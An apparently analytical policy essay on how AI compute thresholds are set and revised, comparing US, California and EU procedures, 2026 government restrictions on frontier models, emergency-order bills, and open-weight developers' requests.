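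The SEC was much faster on the same subject. It proposed a cyber incident rule for publicly traded companies in March 2022 and completed it 16 months later, in July 2023. It avoided much of the argument over definitions by requiring companies to disclose "material" incidents, a term that courts had already interpreted for other purposes. An agency changing a compute threshold could avoid similar arguments if the statute clearly defined which operations count. Otherwise, people could dispute how to count them each time the agency proposed a new number.

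### A number that took Congress eight years to correct

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 set a $50 billion asset threshold for banks, which covered regional lenders such as Comerica and Zions, whose failure would have been much less dangerous than JPMorgan Chase's. In May 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation, suggested raising the threshold to $100 billion. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, also came to think it was too low. The Fed's power to raise the threshold did not extend to the annual stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in May 2018, nearly eight years after the Act and four years after Tarullo's suggestion.

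People still argue about whether the correction was a mistake. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. The bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later, and put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

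A Fed review led by Vice Chair Michael Barr blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who had failed to act forcefully on the problems they found. It also blamed the 2018 law and how the Fed carried it out. It estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022, three months before it failed.

Critics of the review, including Fed governor Michelle Bowman, replied that poor management and weak supervision were enough to explain the failure. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it collapsed. The Fed's stress tests in those years also assumed that interest rates would fall, so the bank might well have passed one. The looser rules probably removed one warning, but supervisors already had others and did too little about them.

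In July 2023, regulators tried to tighten the rules again by proposing stricter capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Despite the recent disaster and their existing legal power, they had not completed the requirements when the administration changed 18 months later.

For AI, the eight-year wait mainly suggests that open-weight developers who outgrow a fixed threshold may wait years for Congress to raise it. It may also suggest that rare corrections tend to be large, since Congress multiplied the bank threshold by five when the Fed governor had suggested doubling it.

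### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose that in January 2027 government testers find that a new closed model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. These are estimates of how long the law would then take to cover new models trained with that much compute. They use the measured durations where possible and rough guesses elsewhere.

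- **SB 53.** Only the California Legislature can lower the 10^26 threshold. In the quick case, it passes a bill by the autumn, which takes effect on January 1, 2028, after 12 months. In the slower case, legislators wait for the Department of Technology's next yearly recommendation, due by January 2028, and the new law takes effect a year after that. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it would need two-thirds of each house.
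- **Ordinary rulemaking.** Assume a federal statute with a threshold of 10^26 and an agency that may lower it. In the quick case, the agency matches the SEC's average of about a year, and the rule takes effect two months later. In the slower case, it takes 13 months to prepare a proposal and 13 more to complete the rule, followed by the same two months.
- **An EU delegated act.** The EU threshold is 10^25, so the law already covers the model and the wait is zero. To test the procedure, suppose instead that the model took 3 × 10^24 operations. Allow six months to draft the act and consult national experts, one for public feedback, one to revise and adopt it, and three for Parliament and the Council to object. That makes 11 months, or 14 if either institution asks for more time.
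- **The Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938).** In the quick case, the Secretary of Energy takes 12 months to produce a new definition and Congress approves it in six, about as long as Florida's legislature took to ratify its nursing home rules. In the slower case, the Secretary takes 26 months and Congress another 12.
- **An upward-only power.** Congress has to pass a new law. In the quick case, it puts the lower number in the next annual defence bill, which takes about a year. In the slower case, it takes four years, as it did after Tarullo's suggestion.

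The table's last column shows how much compute a developer would need to reproduce the model's abilities at the end of the quick case, if the amount needed halves every eight months.

| Design | Quick case | Slower case | Compute needed after the quick case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 12 months | 24 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ordinary rulemaking | 14 months | 28 months | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act, model at 3 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10^25 |
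| EU delegated act, model at 3 × 10^24 | 11 months | 14 months | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 18 months | 38 months, or never | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Upward-only power | 12 months | 48 months, or never | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Some of the quick cases are more likely than others. An agency that wants to lower a threshold can usually do so eventually, but Congress might never vote on the change. In the quick case, the upward-only power looks faster than ordinary rulemaking only because Congress can pass a law without notice and comment. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Congress could also pass a new threshold this way, without waiting for the Secretary.

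A threshold based on the model the regulator tested will also fail to cover later models that match it with less compute. Suppose the agency proposes a threshold of 2 × 10^25, just below the compute used to train the dangerous model. By the time the rule takes effect, 14 months after the discovery, a developer could match the model with less than half that much compute. The agency would have to propose a lower threshold from the start, or a series of falling thresholds, and justify its proposal with a forecast of training efficiency, which would be difficult under a strict burden of proof.

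In this example, the starting threshold mattered more than the procedure for changing it. The EU covers the model immediately, even though changing its threshold would take nearly a year. A legislature could get the same result by starting with a low threshold and light duties, and could still restrict later changes as tightly as open-weight developers wanted. But the low threshold would bring more of those developers under the law from the beginning.

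A US agency could act faster than any of these estimates by using the good-cause exception to skip advance notice. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without first proposing them, usually citing good cause. Of those 128, 55 were responses to COVID-19, and outside the pandemic years agencies issued only two to ten a year. An emergency threshold might take about three months if the White House waived its review, which typically adds several months according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

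### The pace of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Changing a threshold under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would take 18 months in the quick case, long enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would be able to complete tasks of about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work, by the time Congress approved the new threshold.

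Training efficiency is a better guide than METR's task lengths to how fast a compute threshold goes out of date. With an eight-month halving time, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about five in 18 months, so the threshold does not become 32 times too high in that time. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can work on them for longer isn't necessarily better at helping with a biological weapon. Part of the improvement on these tasks also comes from using more compute, which would tend to bring the leading models under the law anyway.

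Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by an average of four months. If an open-weight developer matched the dangerous model in that time without crossing the threshold, every procedure in the table would finish at least seven months too late. Only an emergency rule would be ready with a month to spare. However, the four-month estimate describes general ability, and a particular dangerous skill might take longer to appear in open-weight models, especially if their developers removed the relevant material from the training data.

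On these numbers, safety advocates are probably right that a restrained procedure started after the discovery would finish too late. Under SB 53, a newly covered open-weight developer could publish a transparency report and the model's weights on the same day, so a year's delay would deprive the public of some information, but the developer could release the model either way. A delay matters much more when the law requires developers to reduce a model's risks or pass a test before releasing it.

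### What evidence would settle the point

Most of the available data covers whole regulations. A better study would look only at changes to a single number in an existing rule, and would measure the time from when the agency first had good evidence that the number was wrong. Researchers could use chemical exposure limits, bank asset thresholds and export controls, and analyze tightening and loosening separately. OSHA's benzene limit, which was delayed by nine years, would be one of the slow cases. If most such changes took less than six months, safety advocates would have much less reason to object to notice and comment.

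It would also help to know how long particular dangerous abilities take to spread. Evaluators could run the same biological and cyber tests on closed models and on each new open-weight model, and publish when each first reached a given score, along with its training compute. If open-weight models below the threshold took two years to catch up, all the quick cases in the table would be fast enough. If they took four months, a legislature would need a lower starting threshold or an emergency power.

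If the Department of Technology's first recommendation on SB 53's definitions proposes a different threshold, California may soon provide a direct test of how long the Legislature takes to act on such a proposal.

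## Government powers that a threshold does not limit

Limits on changing a threshold may do little to protect open-weight developers if the government can restrict a particular model under some other law. In 2026 the US government restricted several leading models without changing any threshold.

### What the government did in 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes the order as narrower than many in Washington had expected. It told federal agencies to strengthen their own cybersecurity and set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, compared with up to 90 days in an earlier draft. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

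Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. A company with many users cannot easily tell which are foreigners, so a ban like this can force it to withdraw a model from everyone. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

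On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration and warns that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues report that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the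 end of the month to hire external safety auditors, although Congress has passed no law requiring them to do so.

### The role of a published threshold

The government does not appear to have used a published compute threshold to decide which models to restrict. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", but while the framework is secret, an outside developer cannot check whether its next model will be covered.

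Export law briefly had a public compute threshold. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted open-weight models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This spared developers a burden, but they also lost the clearest statement of which models export controls covered.

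Export controls also lack most of the procedures that protect developers when an agency changes a threshold. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from notice and comment and from the usual right to challenge an agency's reasons in court. A developer can still argue in court that a restriction violates the Constitution.

Open-weight developers are somewhat safer from export controls than Anthropic was, because the rules generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. Officials who want to stop an open-weight model therefore usually have to act before its release, and it is unclear whether they could. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician whom the government required to get an export licence before publishing encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that this requirement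 unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Model weights might get less protection than Bernstein's code, since nobody reads billions of numerical weights to understand a method, as people do with source code.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would confine federal emergency action to a single procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to everyone, to certain categories of people, or to certain "channels of access". The Secretary could therefore forbid a developer from publishing a model's weights but let it sell access to the same model.

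The process begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. If the developer uses all the time it has to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary uses all the time allowed to decide, the timetable is:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
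| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the outcome of the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new finding, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals. A developer may apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Violations can cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

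The bill places the burden of proof on the Secretary only at the hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. There the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase. Federal procurement rules use it as the standard for suspending contractors and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court applied that definition here, the Secretary would have to prove much less than that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

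A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows, unless it claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. After a final order, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must expedite the case, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The June restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. If the Secretary had imposed it through a provisional order and lifted it after the same 19 days, a court would probably never have examined the evidence.

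The bill would still have improved on what happened in June. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. Trahan's November revision may have changed some of these details.

### Making emergency orders the only route

Without another provision, officials could ignore this procedure and use export controls again. The bill therefore lets federal officials, including the President, use only emergency orders to restrict a frontier developer's use or release of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not read another statute as allowing such a restriction unless that statute expressly referred to this section. An action outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

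This exclusivity clause responds to the events of June more directly than anything else in the bills, but it has several gaps. It covers only restrictions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. If officials said they were restricting a model to keep it from foreign competitors, the developer would have to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason, and the officials would hold most of the evidence about their own motives.

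The government can also pressure companies informally. A request like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6 might count as an action with the "effect" of restricting a model, but declaring the request unenforceable does little for a company that complied to stay on good terms with the government.

The more serious gap for open-weight developers is that the clause protects only models above the 10^26 threshold. A developer at 5 × 10^25 would be free of the bill's duties, but the government could still restrict its model under any other applicable law. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26, a developer at 2 × 10^26 would be freed from the bill's duties but would also lose the clause's protection. The drafters could fix this by extending the clause to all general-purpose models, whatever their training compute.

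The clause also does not bind states. If California gave itself the power to order shutdowns, as the governor's November recommendations proposed, the clause would not limit how the state used that power.

Safety advocates worry instead that Congress could replace broad existing powers with weak ones. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed the bill's June predecessor as drafted and asked for "somewhat stronger federal authorities" and narrower limits on state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated among legislators would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Hashim considered that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But the FRONTIER Act's clause has some of the same risk, because officials who narrowly failed to show an imminent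 catastrophe could not use export controls against the same danger.

### Approval before release

Two newer proposals would give the government more control before a model is released. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Independent organisations would test the models, as they would for the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act.

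The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency powers as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process.

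Approval and emergency powers differ mainly in what happens when the government does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release its model unless the Secretary acts, while under the MONITOR Act it must wait for approval. An agency with too few staff would therefore miss dangerous models under the FRONTIER Act and delay harmless ones under the MONITOR Act.

The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline does not mention open-weight models, and neither does Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills. The same approval rule would probably be stricter in practice for open-weight models than for closed ones. An official who approves a closed model can order the company to withdraw it if problems appear, but no one can undo a release of weights. A cautious official would therefore want more evidence before approving one, even if the statute set the same standard for both.

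An approval rule might also face a constitutional challenge. If courts treated publishing weights as protected speech, the law would have to set clear criteria, require a prompt decision, and give the developer access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A law that left applications unanswered for months would then be hard to defend.

A bill that Representative Ted Lieu announced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If companies also had to shut down copies of open-weight models that other people had already downloaded, the bill would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

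### How definitions widen a law

Officials can also gain discretion from the terms that accompany a numerical threshold. The FRONTIER Act defines "substantial modification", which includes releasing weights, as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the detailed criteria.

The immediate effect would be small for most companies, since a substantial modification requires only a new transparency report. But the Under Secretary could order the largest developers to undergo an extra outside assessment after a substantial modification, so a company such as Meta might need one whenever it published the weights of a frontier model. If Congress later required approval for every substantial modification, the same criteria would determine which open-weight releases needed it.

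The bill also uses the term "substantial modification" in its compute count, where it fits badly because releasing weights, which the term covers, uses no training compute. The definition is also circular, because a substantial modification is a change to a frontier model, and the count is supposed to determine whether a model is a frontier model. The Under Secretary would have to resolve this in the criteria.

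Because the count includes later fine-tuning, it is also unclear who qualifies as a frontier developer when one company builds on another's model. A start-up might download an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and spend another 2 × 10^25 on improving it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. It is less clear that the start-up is a frontier developer, because it performed less than a fifth of the operations. The bill's test is whether a company trained a frontier model "using" enough computing power to meet the definition, and the definition includes the original run. A regulator could plausibly read this as covering the start-up, which would then have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and could also be subject to emergency orders.

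The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer on this. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider, with their own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the start-up, that threshold would be 3 × 10^25 operations, so the rule would not cover it.

The result changes if the start-up cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. The Commission then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model classed as posing systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The start-up has used six times that amount, so it would count as a provider. Whether the rules cover the project could thus depend on what another company disclosed. If the Commission lowered the main threshold, the fallback figure would also fall.

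The one-third test appears only in guidelines, so the Commission can change it without a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council would have no formal chance to object. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a small developer is unlikely to risk a lawsuit to prove that the Commission has misread the Act.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves a similar question open, and the answer could decide whether the Secretary may block an open-weight release. One part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". If an older open-weight model already gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is public and that its own model adds no catastrophic risk. Another part excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a model is not exempt just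 because another AI model gives the same help. The bill therefore contains support for both sides of the dispute over baselines for marginal risk.

### Whether emergency powers make a rigid threshold safe

Supporters of a rigid threshold can reply that emergency powers make it safe to adopt. Congress could fix the number or allow officials only to raise it, and the government could use an emergency order for the rare dangerous model that the threshold missed. An order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it, whereas changing a threshold usually takes many months. The action against Anthropic shows that the executive branch can move quickly.

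The reply does not work for the July bill, because its emergency orders apply only above the same compute threshold. It would work only if the Secretary had power over any general-purpose model that met the standard for imminent catastrophic risk. Open-weight developers below the threshold would then have no routine duties, but would face a small chance that the government would stop a release.

The Secretary would also need to know about the model in time. Under the July bill, an outside verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers have to hire a verifier. A small company below the threshold does not have to report anything, so officials might first learn of its model when it appeared online. The Secretary could not instead issue a general order against every model of a certain kind, because each order must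 name the developer and the model.

An order would achieve little once the model's weights were public. It would cover modified versions of the model unless it excluded them, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The need to act before publication also weakens one of the developer's main protections. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip both if the danger is too imminent. An open-weight developer that received notice could publish its model before the order was issued. This gives the Secretary a strong reason to skip the notice in nearly every open-weight case, and the developer would then have to make its arguments after the order was in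 force.

An open-weight developer could lose most of a model's value even under a temporary order. One provisional order and one final order can together last 135 days, slightly longer than the average gap that Epoch AI finds between the best closed and open-weight models. Competitors might well have released something better by the time the orders expire.

Open-weight developers might also find it harder to avoid renewals. A closed developer could add monitoring or restrict who uses its model, then ask the Secretary to lift the order. An open-weight developer would probably have to retrain the model to remove the dangerous ability in a way that users could not easily reverse. If nobody knew how to do that, the Secretary could keep renewing the order on the same grounds, turning an emergency power into a lasting ban on releasing that model's weights.

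## What open-weight developers have asked for

Open-weight developers might still oppose a bill that included every safeguard described so far. Some of their requests have nothing to do with thresholds. Many developers also remember that in 2023 several AI safety groups proposed thresholds low enough to cover open models that thousands of people were using.

### The low thresholds of 2023

Meta's Llama 2 was the best open-weight model in the summer of 2023. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on two trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in today's state laws.

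The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, suggested a much lower figure to NTIA that year. Its proposed rules would have applied to any model trained with about 10^23 operations or scoring above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The group wanted the compute figure updated as algorithms improved, which in practice means lowering it. The Future Society, a think tank, proposed duties for models above 10^23 operations or 68% on MMLU. One duty was to be able to withdraw a model after deployment, which no open-weight developer can do.

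When the Center for AI Policy launched in 2023, it proposed requiring developers to get a government licence for "frontier AI". A model would qualify if it met any of several thresholds, including a score of 70% on MMLU or a trillion tokens of training data. The Center said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied that nearly every recent open model had used at least a trillion tokens, and that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%. One commenter searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found 3,276 results, and concluded that each would need government review.

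The Center's executive director, Thomas Larsen, quickly dropped the data criterion, called the threshold "a work in progress" that would probably change a lot, and promised to exempt existing open-source models. There would also be a fast exemption for clearly harmless models, and later a lower tier with reporting duties but no licence.

Larsen also explained that the definition was so wide because it described the models the government would have power over, only some of which it would restrict. Nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly before training, so a definition that included every dangerous model would also include some harmless ones. The 70% figure came from a version of the marginal-risk argument. Llama 2 scored 68.9%, and Larsen saw little point in regulating weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead. Larsen thought that existing models probably couldn't cause a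 catastrophe, but that people might build something dangerous on top of the best open one.

This is a reasonable defence of a wide definition, but it would not have reassured a developer working on the next open model. Larsen wanted the government to be able to stop the best open models from improving, and therefore set the threshold just above the best existing one. Exempting existing models would have protected people using Llama 2, but Meta still would not have known whether it could release Llama 3.

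Another commenter thought the Center should admit that any threshold low enough to stay useful would cover most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. The commenter suggested a compute or cost threshold that halved every year, which would at least have let developers predict the changes.

By January 2024 the Center had raised its proposed thresholds and wanted to bar developers from open-sourcing models trained with more than 3 × 10^24 operations or scoring above 85% on MMLU. But its model bill later that year gave an administrator full power to change the technical thresholds, so one official could have undone the increase.

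The history also affected how people read SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis lists the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm among the bill's sponsors and The Future Society among its supporters. Both were now backing a compute threshold 1,000 times higher than the one they had proposed a year earlier. An open-weight developer could see that as a change of mind or as a first step toward the lower threshold. The text of a bill can't settle which it was, but the question matters less if the bill stops officials from lowering the threshold.

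### What developers wanted from the threshold

In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author. EleutherAI is a non-profit laboratory that publishes open models. The three organizations objected that the bill gave the Frontier Model Division "broad latitude" to decide which models the bill would cover from 2027.

The developers warned that the bill's compute threshold would become obsolete if it did not rise, because start-ups and universities would soon be using that much compute. They asked for a statutory duty to update the criteria regularly, in consultation with the open-source community and others. They also wanted regulators to respond quickly if advanced models proved not to cause critical harm.

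The bill already partly met this request. According to the Assembly committee, the June version required yearly updates and an advisory committee on open-source AI, but it did not require the Division to raise the threshold when the evidence was reassuring. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closer because it provides for regular reviews of whether to raise the threshold.

*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed the fear of arbitrary changes more clearly. It warned that the Division could change the amount of fine-tuning that brought a model under its oversight, which would invite companies hostile to open source to lobby for a lower threshold. Small teams might then have to hire auditors.

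This was a fair reading of the June text, which had a cost floor for training a model but none for fine-tuning one. If the Division had cut the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^23, a team that spent about $70,000, at Heim and Koessler's rates, improving somebody else's covered model would have become a developer with its own legal duties. The final text almost completely fixed this problem by adding a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which at the same rates is about 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

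### Requests that no threshold clause can meet

A threshold determines who has duties under a law, but it can't make those duties possible to carry out. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face argued that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that customers won't write ransom notes with it, and that the developer of an open model cannot control its users either. Raising the threshold would exempt smaller developers from such a duty, but a company like Meta might still be covered.

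Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, proposes that a developer's duties in these cases should instead depend on what it knows and controls, but does not argue for a general exemption for open projects. One example is a California law requiring operating systems to collect users' ages. It suited Apple and Microsoft, but many versions of the free operating system Linux have no central user accounts, and volunteers maintain some versions. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the bill to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

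Here a drafting change solved the problem without defeating the law's purpose, because the companies that could collect ages still had to do so. The same exclusion would work badly in a law about catastrophic risk. A developer could avoid the law by publishing a dangerous model under a free licence, which would also make the model harder to control.

In 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking California to amend its AI Transparency Act, which would require developers to revoke licences in some circumstances. Open-source licences are normally irrevocable, so that people can build on the software without fear of losing it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, circulated a reply accusing these companies of deliberately misunderstanding open-source licensing. Legislators may therefore have to choose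 which part of the open-source community to satisfy.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, was the largest appeal of the year but was less specific. Its first signatories included Hugging Face, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Microsoft put the final number at more than 270 organisations. The letter conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", to tie protections to demonstrated harms, and not to treat all distillation as theft.

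A burden-of-proof clause could meet the request about demonstrated harms. But the letter did not mention thresholds or the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the day before. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limit on open weights, a reasonable worry after what had happened to Claude Fable 5. A threshold clause would do little to prevent either. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports a similar appeal in December from the Business Software Alliance, which emphasised lower costs.

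Some developers would reject any threshold on release. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, distinguishes releasing a model (publishing its weights) from deploying it (running it for some purpose). He wants legislators to regulate only deployment. The largest companies rarely release their best models, so rules on release would barely affect them, unlike rules on deployment.

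Howard's approach would work well for a hospital or bank that runs an open model, since regulators can find such organizations and they have a lot to lose. It would do much less to stop someone who downloads the weights to plan an attack in private. Howard counts private use as deployment, so the law would apply to that person, but the authorities might not find out until after the attack.

| Request | Who made it | What could meet it |
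|---|---|---|
| A threshold that rises as models prove safe | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | A duty to review the number and raise it |
| No arbitrary changes by officials | *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* | A floor in the statute, or an upward-only power |
| A say in updates | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Required consultation, or a seat on a board |
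| Protection for models already in use | Critics of the Center for AI Policy's 2023 proposal | An express exemption for released models |
| Restrictions only for demonstrated harms | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | A burden of proof |
| No duty to control other people's use | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face | Different duties |
| Licences that developers never have to revoke | GitHub and its partners | Different duties |
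| No rules on releasing weights | Howard | A law that covers only deployment |

Neither the 2024 letter from Mozilla and its partners nor the July 2026 letter included a request for a numerical threshold fixed in statute or a ban on lowering it. Open-weight developers might well welcome either measure, but offering them might not end the opposition.

### How opponents responded when SB 1047 changed

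SB 1047 comes closest to testing whether drafting concessions win support, because legislators amended it repeatedly in response to open developers. By June 2024, the bill included the open-source board seat and the fixed $100 million cost test. Its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, and the Assembly committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" about kill switches.

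According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 140 companies said that summer that they appreciated the amendments but still had "core concerns", including the burden on developers. Other businesses told Wiener that the bill would affect start-ups because its threshold was arbitrary and could shift. Officials could not change the cost test, however.

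Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face had complained that the bill's standard of "reasonable assurance" was too vague. After further amendments in August, the final text instead used "reasonable care", which courts know well from negligence cases. It also added the fine-tuning floor and a duty to consider open-source input.

After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) credited "many of the positive changes" but still urged Governor Newsom to pursue alternatives. It singled out the provision that gave the Board of Frontier Models oversight of the compute thresholds without requiring the Board to update them "as AI proves safe". An online petition, *Open Letter*, asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would stifle open-source development.

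Mozilla's complaint was accurate, since the final text required yearly regulations but did not specify that good evidence should lead to a higher threshold. Legislators could have added that in a sentence. Nobody knows whether it would have changed Mozilla's position, but it probably would not have been enough, because the August letter also included a request for significant changes to the bill's "fundamental structure". The case is therefore weak evidence that concessions don't work.

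Lighter duties seem to have done more than better threshold clauses to win open-weight developers' support. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed mainly transparency duties, and a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Mistral, another open-weight developer, signed it. Both companies faced the same 10^25 threshold, so the threshold alone can't explain the difference.

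The FRONTIER Act is a small second test. *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's widely read AI newsletter, describes the first analysis of the bill he saw. The critic accepted that the bill would not kill open source, but called it awful because "the regulator could move the thresholds". The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only a power to increase them, so the critic either missed this limit or was not reassured by it. One unnamed critic is not much evidence, but the reaction suggests that a clause must be very easy to understand to reassure anyone.

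Even an outright exemption may not satisfy open-weight advocates. Mowshowitz reads Representative Lieu's shutdown bill as leaving out open-weight models, because it applies only to models that a company hosts. He expects advocates to oppose it anyway, for fear that a later change to the definition will include open-weight models, which no drafting can fully rule out.

All of this evidence comes from people who write to legislators or argue online. Most are companies, investors or organisations with policy staff, and some signatories of the July letter mainly sell closed models. Someone who fine-tunes models at home may care much more about released models than about how officials revise a threshold. A survey that showed such developers the clauses and asked which would affect their plans would be more useful than another open letter.

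### Whether reassurance is worth a slower law

Mowshowitz thinks no bill can fully satisfy the opponents, because a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it. He complains that critics accuse a bill of killing open source even when it puts strict duties on closed laboratories and, in practice, none on open models. If he is right, each concession makes the law slower without winning any votes.

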